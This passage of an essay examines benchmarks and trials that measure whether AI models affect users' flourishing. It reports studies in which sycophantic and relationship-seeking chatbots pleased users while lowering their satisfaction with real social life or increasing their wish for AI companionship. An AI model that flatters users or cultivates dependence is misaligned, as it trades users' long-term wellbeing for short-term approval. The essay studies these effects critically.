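Suppose that having an assistant write their proofs raises every student's hedonic score by 0.5 and lowers every student's eudaimonic score by 0.5. The students keep their positions relative to one another, so the correlation is still 0.96. Someone using that correlation to predict the assistant's effect would expect eudaimonic scores to rise by 0.48 (0.5 × 0.96), but they fell by 0.5.

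The correlation of 0.16 is more relevant to the assistant because it compares activities. But people chose those activities themselves, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if a system changed the mix. A system that optimises for mood may also find options that were rare in the original data, such as unlimited flattery. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people or systems start optimising it. A designer needs to know whether the replies that most improve mood also improve growth or relationships, and only experiments that vary the replies can show that.

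### How three proposals choose

Three recent proposals avoid relying on mood alone. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions for language models covering seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have a fixed correct answer. For the others, language models playing experts in each dimension grade the replies. These graders also score replies to questions from other dimensions if they rate the replies as relevant to their own dimension, so an answer about retirement savings can earn marks for relationships by suggesting a talk with the family.

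The total is the geometric mean of the seven scores, which is the seventh root of their product. OpenAI's o3 had the highest total, 72, of the 28 models tested, all of which have since been superseded. Its scores ranged from 88 for finances to 43 for faith. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment, though they call it somewhat arbitrary.

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that high scores would not hide low ones, but it has little effect on o3's total, since the ordinary average of its scores is 73. The choice of dimensions matters more. Without the faith dimension, o3's total would have been 78. Six of the dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because of research linking it to flourishing, so the criticism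 that researchers impose their own values through such measures applies here too.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. The multiple-choice questions about character ask whether the narrators of two short scenarios did something clearly wrong. GPT-4o mini got 6% on these questions, while guessing among the four answers would give about 25%. The same model got 85% for its free-text replies about character, so the two parts of the score are not measuring the same quality.

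If the benchmark included Leila's request, a bare refusal would get the minimum score, the same as a harmful reply. A finished proof and a good hint could both score well. The judges would grade only the content of the reply, without knowing whether Leila passed her exam or slept better. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether a model's advice helps them flourish.

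In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, give more attention to effects on users. They argue that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, should promote flourishing as well as prevent harm. They describe four families of theories, which identify wellbeing with happiness, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods, or the excellent use of human capacities. They don't choose one, because they think flourishing depends on how all these elements interact.

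Their example of this interaction is a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. Leila's case is harder because the theories disagree, at least for tonight. The full proof is better for her happiness, the hint is better for the use of her capacities, and her desires conflict because she wants both to finish and to become a mathematician.

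The measures that Laukkonen and colleagues suggest are less neutral than their theory. They want researchers to look beyond passing emotions to autonomy, skill and resilience. Because long-term studies are slow, they propose using short-term changes in autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs of self-determination theory, as early indicators. They also suggest tracking "scaffolded success", in which the assistant helps someone complete a task and learn to do it alone. By that standard, the hint is clearly better than the finished proof. This choice is largely eudaimonic, though reasonable for a student.

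In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Their "Return on Flourishing" is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent. Total flourishing is a weighted sum, so a gain in one dimension can cancel a loss in another. To prevent this, they add conditions that an AI project must meet before it expands. For example, no important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss.

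They illustrate the rule with an imaginary company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The project would not pass automatically, and the company would have to redesign it. They present the framework as untested and not ready to serve as an AI system's reward. It also has no separate dimension for skill, so evaluators could miss Leila's loss unless they added a measure of learning, as Ruan and colleagues do in the workplace example.

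### Trials that followed users

A few trials have measured what happens to people who use these systems for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest divergence between liking and benefit. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous, and inclined to claim feelings and show an interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

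In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions improved mood slightly more after each conversation, but this advantage also faded. After a month, they had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). But people who had used them were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

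A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore have chosen the warmer versions without improving users' health. The evidence of dependence is weaker. Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, but about a quarter would show this pattern anyway if changes in wanting and liking were random and unrelated. The comparison between versions is more informative, and implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version, though with considerable uncertainty.

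In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or had no assigned AI. One version of the AI was sycophantic, agreeing with users and affirming their views, while a neutral version offered several perspectives. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version and thought it understood them better, but they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

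They spent no less time with others, so the difference was in how they experienced that time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. The effect is small, and they had preregistered this outcome only as exploratory. Ruan and colleagues also point out that the main comparisons are between two kinds of AI, although the trial included a group without AI. The problem is worse in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, because everyone in it used a chatbot.

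Immediate and later benefits sometimes go together. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American undergraduates an app called Flourish, whose chatbot suggests exercises such as expressing gratitude or having a meaningful conversation with someone. Over six weeks, app users gained more than a waiting-list group in positive affect, belonging and resilience. Their score on a broad flourishing scale stayed level while the other group's fell slightly. Ruan and colleagues' formula subtracts the earlier score from the later one, so it would put the app's return on that scale near zero. Ruan and colleagues ask for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but their formula leaves it out.

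The app is an encouraging example of a system that directs people towards each other, but the evidence for it is modest. Negative affect, depression and academic self-efficacy didn't improve, and none of the differences in trend would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. The comparison students were on a waiting list and knew they were missing something, which may have affected their answers. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker, and a third advises it and owns shares in it.

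Longer studies are rarer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with people. The researchers adjusted for the heavy dropout, but they didn't assign anyone to use the service, so people may have turned to it because their friendships were already weakening.

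### Who chooses the goal, and who sees the record?

An assistant that always gave hints would suit Leila better than Dan, a nursing student who has to pass one mathematics course and looks after his sick mother. If he asks for the same proof, finishing quickly may give him time for what he cares about most. The assistant can't tell them apart from the request alone, and insisting on Dan's mathematical growth would be paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide what a system should help them pursue, including whether it should simply follow instructions. They distinguish guidance a user has authorised from goals a developer imposes.

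But a user's choice in the moment is a poor substitute for a considered goal. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try three unlabelled versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They chose after short conversations, too early to have noticed any effect on their relationships. The system can also change what people choose, as the increased demand for companionship in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests.

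Experience may help with some choices. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it overestimated the benefit. Leila might therefore try both kinds of help for a few weeks, check how well she solves problems without AI, and then choose a setting for the term. If she chose hints and later asked for a full proof at eleven at night, the assistant could remind her of her choice once and then do as she asked. The setting would be pointless if the assistant never reminded her, but refusing would hold her in November to a choice she made in September, even if she had a good reason to change it.

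A system that tracked Leila's mood, friendships and sense of purpose for months would also hold sensitive information that her university or an advertiser might want. People already disclose a lot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, and relationship-seeking versions of the model increased it. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so there is little evidence so far that this loss of privacy improves users' health. For workplaces, Ruan and colleagues recommend keeping individual answers confidential and giving employers only aggregated results.

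Much of the measurement can happen outside the assistant. A developer could recruit consenting students, randomly assign them to receive finished answers, hints or no AI help, and measure mood, satisfaction, autonomy and unaided work separately over a term. The assistant would then need to store only the goals Leila had set and, if she agreed, her progress on unaided problems. Such a trial would mostly show average effects, so people like Dan would still need an easy way to change the default.
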